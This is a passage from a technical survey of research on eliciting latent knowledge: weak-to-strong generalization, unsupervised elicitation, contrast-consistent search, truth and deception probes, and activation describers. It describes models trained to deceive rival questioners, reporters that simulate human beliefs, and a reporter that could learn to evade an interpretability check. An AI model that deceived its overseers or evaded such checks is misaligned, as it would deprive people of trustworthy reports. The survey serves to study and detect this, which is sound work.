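The student improves in the first case only because it cannot represent the person's mistakes. If it can easily copy them, the theorem still applies but guarantees no gain. A positive guarantee requires that the student be unable to learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers. That is plausible for a linear layer on top of fixed features, but much less so for a large language model whose every weight can change. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result, including the gain's dependence on misfit, to classification with cross-entropy loss. It also weakens the convexity condition by considering blends of k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

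Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's, up or down, by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that fits its supervisor perfectly therefore can't improve on it. Disagreement makes improvement possible but doesn't ensure it, since the student might disagree where the supervisor is right. Training on weak labels also pushes the student to reduce this disagreement. The bound doesn't assume that the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy, so it also applies to the human simulator.

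### When copying has a cost

A student model might not copy its supervisor's mistakes, because doing so would make it get other examples wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formalizes this with a condition called expansion, which requires, roughly, that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student that usually gives neighbors the same answer can't copy a mistake without also getting some of those neighbors wrong.

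They tested this on film reviews, using a very crude supervisor that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label when the counts were equal. A student that only counted words could copy this rule perfectly. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on a pretrained language model's representations of the reviews. On negative reviews, where the measured expansion was high (0.85), the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. On positive reviews, where expansion was lower (0.50), the student's worst error rate was 35%, slightly above the supervisor's 33%. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the rule had left unlabeled.

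The expansion assumption rules out mistakes that are easy to copy. It would probably hold for a person's random slips in the SmartVault, since similar plans would usually have the right label. It could easily fail for looped camera feeds. The plans most similar to one that loops the feed may mostly loop it too, and a person would mislabel them all. The student could then copy the whole group of mistakes without getting anything else wrong.

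### Weak labels as a hint about the concept

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, each with its own way of answering. The weak supervisor uses the concept the developers want but answers badly. In the paper's example, developers want a model that talks like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, talks like one but names the wrong actor when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

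Under this model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on biased labels passes on some of the bias. Keeping the student close to the original strong model doesn't fix this, because that model's usual mixture of concepts is also wrong for the task. They instead propose refinement, in which developers put some of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, have it answer the training questions again, and train on the new answers. In their test, GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman.

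This works because, in the framework, the weak supervisor always draws on the right concept, and the mathematics requires that its mistakes don't resemble any other concept the strong model has. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a similar framework, whose key assumption is that only the frequency of each concept changes between the original model and the target. A person's mix-ups about actors may satisfy such conditions, but a person's beliefs about the vault don't. A model trained on human text is likely to have the concept "what a person would think", and the person's mistakes match that concept exactly.

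Two labels that repeat human mistakes could be enough to make a strong model learn what a person believes instead of what is true. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the labels reflect the truth rather than a person's beliefs, and assume that each label fits the concept behind it with probability 0.95. Correct labels on easy cases don't change the odds, since both concepts predict them. A label that repeats a typical human mistake has probability 0.95 under the belief concept and 0.05 under the truth, so it shifts the odds toward belief by a factor of 19. Truth is still ahead after one such label, but two shift the odds by a factor of 361, to more than 3 to 1 in favor of belief. Refinement would then give the model's best account of what a person believes.

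*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes the training process in two-layer networks. The true reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Pretraining narrows the strong model's search for the target task's direction to a small region, and training on a weak model's outputs lets it find the direction. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the size of the region, and doesn't depend on the full input size, d. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, the strong model needs on the order of 1,000 examples (ignoring constants and logarithms), while a learner without this pretraining would need at least on the order of 10,000. Training on the weak model's outputs also preserves what the strong model learned about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the target task can erase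 features similar to the target.

This explains well how a few flawed labels could bring out something a model has already partly learned. But the proof assumes that every unit in the weak model already points almost exactly along the target direction, which excludes a supervisor that has learned the wrong feature. It also never guarantees that the student's alignment error will be lower than the supervisor's. The proof doesn't require the target to be true, so if the supervisor's units pointed toward what people believe, and the student had the matching region from pretraining, the student should learn that belief as efficiently as it would learn the truth.

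### Choosing labels without a supervisor

If the supervisor's mistakes are the problem, one response is to do without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data and then fine-tune it on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

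U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model would guess each label correctly from all the others. The last term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. α, usually 20 to 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

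Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The claims can be labeled true or false in 16 ways, but opposite claims can't have the same label, which leaves four. One of these favors honesty and cheating, and another favors lying and correct code, so the labels in each don't predict each other well. The other two are the sensible labeling and its opposite, and the model's understanding of "harmless" makes the sensible one more likely.

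The search can't try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so it starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, though it accepts fewer of these as it goes on.

The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on different labels. The math task used the 8-billion-parameter model, and the other tasks used the 70-billion-parameter model.

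| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's choice) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (true labels) |

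The blog task is the most relevant to ELK because the human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have made poor supervision. The result on misconceptions is also encouraging, since the model favored the truth over common false beliefs. But many corrections to these are online, so pretraining leakage may explain some of the result.

ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that random mistakes are the easiest to overcome. However, Wen and colleagues compared the labels by putting labeled examples in a prompt, which holds far fewer than a training set, so random mistakes may have had less chance to average out. They suspect that ICM's labels worked better because those labels match the model's own understanding of the task.

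In a larger test, they used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained using high-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the scores measure that model's preferences, not whether the answers were true.

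Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They secretly defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", then asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because its search can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the question.

### Later tests of unsupervised elicitation

Some of ICM's success probably comes from showing the model what kind of task it is doing. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models a few examples with random labels, which carry no information about the right answers. This alone recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones. The baseline in these comparisons, a pretrained model that has never learned to answer questions, is also easy to improve on.

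The model's own labels worked as well as true labels with about 2,000 training examples, but true labels did better with about 30,000. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs on true labels teach the model new things, which its own labels can't do. This isn't a serious problem for ELK, which aims only to get out what the model already knows. The researchers' more relevant worry is that these methods may fail where people hold a false belief that is both consistent and salient.

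Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a milder version of that worry. They used several kinds of probe and, instead of ICM, a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Each math problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and they gave one of the two, chosen at random, a distracting feature. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points.

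Every method except certain combinations of probes sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The methods that did this included some trained on correct labels for an easier task, so a little reliable supervision there didn't fix the problem. Canavan and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly find whatever feature is most salient.

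The methods also had trouble under two other conditions. In one test, they had to rank harmless computer commands above malicious ones after seeing training data in which at least 99% of the commands were harmless. No method that relied on this data scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A vault's owner could face the same imbalance if nearly all the plans on file are honest. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as on math problems.

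### Whether consistency favors the truth

Christiano and colleagues object to choosing a reporter by its consistency, because a bad reporter can also learn to look consistent. The human simulator, for example, answers every question from the single model of the world that a person would form from the footage. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the simulator will answer consistently, but falsely, that the diamond is on its pedestal, the thief's bag is empty and the camera works.

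People contradict themselves, so a long series of cross-checks might expose a reporter that copied a person faithfully. But penalizing contradictions during training would reward the reporter for simulating a more careful person, who would still believe what the camera shows.

ICM's rules against contradictions are much simpler than this, and Wen and colleagues don't think they explain its success. Removing them made little difference on the misconceptions task. On the task of comparing replies, removing them almost always led the search to give every example the same label, so the rules mainly prevent useless solutions. Mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success, and it can favor either reporter.

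Suppose there are 1,000 plans for the vault, and the truth and a person's belief differ on 100 of them. Assume that neither set of labels contains a contradiction and that both score the same on the other 900. If the model can predict each of the 100 true labels with probability 0.90, they add 100 × log 0.90, or about −10.5, to the sum. If it can predict each of the person's labels with probability 0.95, those add about −5.1, so ICM would choose the person's beliefs. With the probabilities swapped, it would choose the truth. The outcome again depends on salience, meaning how easily the model can predict a concept's label for one plan from its labels for the others.

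*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account that covers ICM, debate and related methods. It treats coherence as a regularizer that favors behavior already likely under the pretrained model, and argues that pretrained models are the best available basis for such a regularizer because they have learned from the largest sample of data. This is a good reason to expect the method to work on mathematics, where people have written down a lot of correct reasoning. It gives less reason for confidence about hidden tampering, where most of the relevant text would come from people who believed what they saw.

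One possible improvement is to let ICM or a similar method find several coherent sets of labels, then use a few cases with known answers to choose between them. Canavan and colleagues tried combinations of this kind, which helped only partly. A few checked answers can rule out ordinary distractions, for example by showing that the developers want truth and not political leaning. But in the SmartVault, people can check only the cases where the truth and their beliefs agree, so those cases can't rule out the human simulator.

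## Reading a model's knowledge from its internals

Two reporters can give the same answers in every case that people can check and still arrive at them differently. Interpretability researchers look for that difference. In the SmartVault example, the simplest hope is that one neuron in the predictor, a single number it computes, is high when the diamond is in the room and low when it isn't. The owner could then check that neuron before approving a plan.

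Christiano and colleagues compare ELK with mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a network computes its outputs. They think that if one neuron is enough to answer a question, either interpretability or fine-tuning could get the answer fairly easily. Researchers could search through the neurons by hand or train a reporter with a regularizer that favors using few neurons. Either approach might instead find a neuron for "a person thinks there is a diamond", but researchers might be able to rule it out by looking at how it relates to other neurons.

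In the hard cases of ELK, a familiar concept such as "diamond" may correspond to a very complicated function of the predictor's activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how complex an interpretation has to become, and how researchers or their tools decide which interpretation is correct.

### How complex an interpretation can become

Christiano and colleagues use an example in Conway's Game of Life to show why complexity matters. The Game of Life is a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. In their example, the predictor models every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. People explain the changing counts with a short list of objects, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. Each kind of object is really a particular pattern of cells.

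A direct translator has to store these patterns. If an object fills a whole block and its pattern has no regularity, storing it takes a million bits. The human simulator needs only the person's rules, and the rule for the same object is still one line long ("moves diagonally at speed 1"). A general preference for simple interpretations would then favor the human simulator. A preference for fast ones might too, because comparing every cell with a stored pattern can take longer than reasoning about a few objects.

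In the worst case, the interpretation is more complex than the predictor, so it can be flexible enough to show the structure researchers are looking for even if the predictor doesn't contain it.

### Choosing between interpretations

Researchers comparing rival interpretations of a network would probably check whether their readings of its different parts fit together, and whether each reading uses a concept the network already has or builds that concept from scratch. Christiano and colleagues point out that these checks amount to regularizers. If researchers could define them completely, developers could use them as a training loss for a reporter or as a recipe for automated interpretability, and either would plausibly solve ELK. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard interpretability and fine-tuning as extremely closely related. Without a complete definition, nobody knows whether techniques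 that work on today's models will work on stronger ones.

One proposed check starts with a harmless-looking property of a plan, such as repeatedly accessing one place in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it gives plans with the property a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond. A person who doesn't know about this mechanism would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for good footage. A human simulator would therefore report each for about 25% of these plans, but almost never both. If the reports were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator's reports would not show this negative correlation, because the two events are independent in the predictor's model.

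Penalizing the odd correlation would favor the direct translator until training found a reporter that evades the check. Such a reporter could simulate a person, search for correlations the check would catch, and adjust its answers to remove them. If the predictor is very large, this could take less computation than direct translation.

### Many mappings fit the same answers

In logic, an interpretation specifies what each word in a set of sentences refers to, and the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. Training a reporter on a person's answers in effect searches for an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes those answers true. The interpretation that pairs "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds is only one candidate.

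Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states. If people label 24 of these states "safe" or "gone", an unrestricted interpretation can assign either label to each of the other 1,000, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ interpretations fit all the labels. Restricting interpretations to a single neuron makes a chance match unlikely, because a neuron that is on or off at random would match all 24 labels only about once in 17 million tries. But the restriction doesn't exclude a neuron that tracks what a person believes rather than what is true. If the labels cover only cases that people judge correctly, that neuron also matches all 24.

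More labels and a complexity penalty would rule out most of the scrambled interpretations. They would not necessarily rule out a reporter that builds its interpretation as it goes, by predicting what a person would answer and then interpreting the activations so that the answer is true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true. Such a reporter never alters a truth value once it has chosen its interpretation, so it is an honest translator in a narrow sense, but it is no more useful than a human simulator.

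Researchers could respond by training the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, so that it learns to take the network's structure into account, and by tracking each concept from when it first appears in the predictor's training. The reporter might still copy the experts' systematic mistakes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm as well as matching its answers. Researchers replace part of the network's state with the state it would have on another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map between the network and the algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm. In one experiment,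 untrained language models with random weights passed 100% of the tests for an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something.

Linear maps avoid this problem, but using them assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. More encouragingly, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models trained, so a simple map that works is better evidence than a complicated one.

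Even for small trained networks, several explanations can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different circuits that explain a network's behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

### How a supervised probe works

Most attempts to read truth from activations use linear probes. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run the model on each, and record its activations h at one layer. They then fit the formula

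P(true | h) = σ(w · h + b)

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression. Fitting changes only w and b, and the model stays as it was. A simpler method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

A probe is a very small reporter, so truth and belief can fit its training labels equally well. In the earlier two-feature example, let the activations be t for the truth and 2b for the belief. On easy cases, the average is (1, 2) when the diamond is there and (−1, −2) when it is gone, so difference-in-means gives the weights (2, 4). When tampering succeeds, the activations are (−1, 2) and the score is −2 + 8 = 6, so the probe wrongly reports that the diamond is safe. Access to the activations doesn't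 help here because the labels still don't separate truth from belief.

Some probes separate truth from a specific property that could be mistaken for it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one that projects activations onto two directions, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negative). "Paris is not in Italy" is true but negative, and a badly trained probe can confuse the two properties. Researchers can correct for polarity because they can easily label examples of both properties.

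### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Collin Burns led a project that tried to find truth in activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

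1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between them, which is the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

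The probe minimizes the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, whereas answering 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example. The loss treats true and false symmetrically, so something else has to determine which end of the scale means "yes". In their tests, the researchers used whichever choice was more accurate.

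On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have kept the knowledge internally even as its answers got worse. However, it behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt format rather than the wrong answers.

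Burns and colleagues presented their work as an empirical counterpart to ARC's worst-case problem, but they did not test models that were actively deceiving anyone. CCS also requires the model to be actively evaluating whether the input is true, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when models do this.

### Finding whatever is prominent

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can meet the same consistency conditions. If a property h equals 0 or 1, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives two probabilities that always add up to 1, one of which is 0, so the loss is zero. The property could be whether a diamond is in the room, whether a person thinks it is, or whether the question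 has an even number of letters.

The theorem shows that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth in particular. It doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every property it covers, or that training will find them. What training finds depends on which features are salient in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and a set of film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and from many random starting points it learned to identify the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion.

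A subtler test, closer to ELK, used a prompt with examples in which Alice correctly answered questions about the topic of a text, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't state her answers for new texts. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting point, predicted what Alice would say about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Such a probe is a human simulator, and someone who checked it only on other topics would find nothing wrong. Simpler clustering methods were less affected.

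The clustering methods also generally made predictions similar to those of CCS. In the original experiments, using the main direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differed reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, so the consistency loss may have contributed little. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the hidden assumption is that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

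Burns hoped that truth-like features would be few enough to list and then tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They expect more sophisticated consistency checks to have the same problem. This seems right, but their experiments made the competing opinion very prominent in the prompt, so they don't show how often a check would find a person's belief instead of the truth when the prompt doesn't include that belief.

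### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a more direct test. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, when "Bob" appears the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

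The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could learn either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false example above every true one.

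The probes' outputs usually matched the truth. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. CCS recovered 54% on the same test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the unlabeled data, including Bob's hard questions, so it loses much of the advantage of not needing labels.

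The choice of layer mattered a great deal, because probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on familiar data. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts, so someone facing the real problem could use it too.

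These results are good evidence that the truth can remain readable in a model's internals when its output is wrong, but weaker evidence about human simulators. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the model learned in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a large predictor may have learned about people's beliefs throughout its training. The fine-tuning also taught the model to answer correctly for Alice, which may have kept the truth easy to find.

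### Truth and deception probes since 2025

Recent work has concentrated on detecting models that state falsehoods on purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes how to train a typical probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers instruct the model to be honest or deceptive about true statements, then fit a logistic regression to its activations after layer 22. They use 1,000 ordinary requests to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. The researchers also train probes on Chinese models, which are a natural test case because they may know more about censored topics than they report.

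Reported scores vary widely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a 2025 study whose probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside their training data. In work from 2026, the average was 0.376 for four models after further reinforcement learning and 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Scores below chance may seem to show that a model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

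Jayabahu shows that the labels could produce the same result. In the experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every time, so that a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are identical there. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that has learned the prescribed answer ranks rival cases backwards when scored on truth. A probe's scores for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 on these cases, so one that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

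The table gives AUROC for the truth in conversations with rivals, measured at the last layer.

| Model | Why it deceives rivals | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (average of three runs) | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
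| Llama-3.1-8B (different training settings) | Reward | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same answer every time, so about half of their answers were false by coincidence, and their probes did not reverse.

The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the prompt states the secret value and the probe may be reading a copy of the input. The probe also had about twice as many training examples, including correctly labeled conversations with rivals. The SmartVault equivalent would be correctly labeled cases of successful tampering, which the owner lacks. More usefully, a probe trained only on conversations with allies reached 1.000 at some earlier layer in the models whose last-layer probes reversed and whose other layers Jayabahu plots. This fits what Mallen and colleagues found about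 middle layers.

Jayabahu also produced two probes that behave like the two reporters. For the same model and prompt, both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, so testing them on honest conversations alone would give no reason to prefer either. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 for truth and the other 0.080. The better probe was fitted on a different prompt and left unchanged, while the other was refitted to the prompt under test.

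Training data seems to matter more than the type of probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on a model playing an "anti-factual" character. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training examples. One was trained on simple factual statements outside any conversation, and it can work poorly when the model is chatting. Role-play is a hard case for a lie detector because a model that voices a character's false beliefs may not be trying to deceive anyone.

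A deception probe that detects only an intention to mislead would also miss the basic ELK failure. The vault's predictor can forecast footage from a hacked camera without intending anything, and the owner still needs to know what the predictor represents about the diamond.

Looking inside a model isn't always necessary. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Interpretability tools recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs. However, a model keeping one word secret is easier to question than a predictor, because anyone can recognize the right word once they have it.

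The models in Jayabahu's tests date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones. Larger models may have clearer representations of the truth, but also of people's beliefs.

### Telling two reporters apart from the inside

Changing a model's internal values can provide evidence beyond a probe's score. In the SmartVault, the diamond's location helps determine what the camera records, and the footage determines what a watcher believes. If researchers find two neurons that agree in every case they can check, they can test what one of them represents by forcing it to its "gone" value on an ordinary plan, in which nobody touches the camera. If the neuron represents the diamond, the predicted footage should now show an empty pedestal. If it represents the watcher's belief, the predicted footage should stay the same, though predictions of what the watcher does next might change.

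This experiment distinguishes the neurons without any labeled cases of successful tampering, which comparing their values on the checked cases could not do. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea for training, in which they would penalize a reporter for depending on variables far downstream in the predictor's computation. They thought this might force even a bad reporter to do something like direct translation internally, but the reporter could mix that translation with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. They were more excited about comparing the reasons why different reporters give consistent answers, though they had no precise definition of a reason.

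The experiment works only if the researchers have found variables that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns against treating a probe's success at decoding a concept as evidence that the network computes it. When Mallen and colleagues changed activations along different probes' directions, difference-in-means had a much larger effect on the model's output than ordinary logistic regression, although the two recovered almost the same share of the gap in the hardest test (69% and 68%). Two probes can therefore be about equally accurate even if the model relies much more on what one of them finds. A predictor might also keep several copies of a fact, so that changing one has little effect.

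A weaker kind of internal evidence can show that something is wrong but not what is true. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from the usual pattern. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behavior. The detector may have partly responded to the name in the prompt, but its AUROC was only about 0.7 to 0.9 on three datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it didn't respond to the name alone. In the vault, the owner could use an alarm like this to reject a plan. The alarm would also have to avoid going off for honest plans that are merely unfamiliar, or the owner would reject most of the useful ones.

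A probe also detects only what its labels define. An owner who has never thought of a particular attack on the camera has no labels for it, which is one reason to train models to describe activations in words.

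## Training one model to describe another's activations

An activation describer is a language model trained to describe in words what another model's activations contain. Users can ask it new questions or read a description to see what it mentions. It is the closest practical equivalent of the reporter in the ELK report, since it takes in a model's internal state and answers in plain language.

### From activations to an answer

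Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built describers that start as copies of the model they will describe. One of these "oracles" answers a question in four steps:

1. The researchers run the subject model on some text and record its activations at one layer, usually halfway through the network. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives one vector, which is a long list of numbers.
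2. They write a prompt for the describer that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question.
3. As the describer processes this prompt, they add each recorded vector to the describer's own activation at the matching placeholder, near the start of the network.
4. The describer carries on as usual and writes an answer.

If h is the describer's own activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded vector, the third step replaces h with

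h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If v has length 200 and h has length 10, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition but keeps its direction. The describer never receives the text that the subject model read.

In the SmartVault example, the owner would record the predictor's activations while it forecasts the footage for a plan, then give them to the describer and ask whether the diamond is still in the room. How reliable the answer is depends on how the describer was trained.

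### Training on known answers

The first large dataset for training one model to describe another's activations was LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt released in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how they built it. A "control prompt" gives the subject model some attribute, such as a persona or a goal. Another language model writes this prompt, a question about the attribute, and the answer. The researchers record the subject model's activations under the prompt, and the describer learns to answer the question from them.

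Karvonen and colleagues added two kinds of training data. The first was yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. For the second, the describer was trained to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones, which needs no labels. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about a million examples took ten GPU hours, so this kind of describer would easily meet ARC's competitiveness requirement.

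The ELK problem remains, because all the training answers were available without looking inside the model. A describer could fit them by reporting what the subject model represents, or by working out roughly what text the model was reading and answering as any reader of that text would. The second strategy, which researchers call text inversion, is the describer's version of the human simulator.

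In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less rewarding. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The describer had to answer it from activations recorded during the first part. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. However, the right answers come from what the subject model later wrote, so a predictor that represents a hacked camera but never mentions it would provide no examples of that knowledge to train on.

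### Training on reconstruction

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that learn together without any questions or answers. The describer receives one activation vector and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the describer when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original.

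The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. Their NLAs for Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

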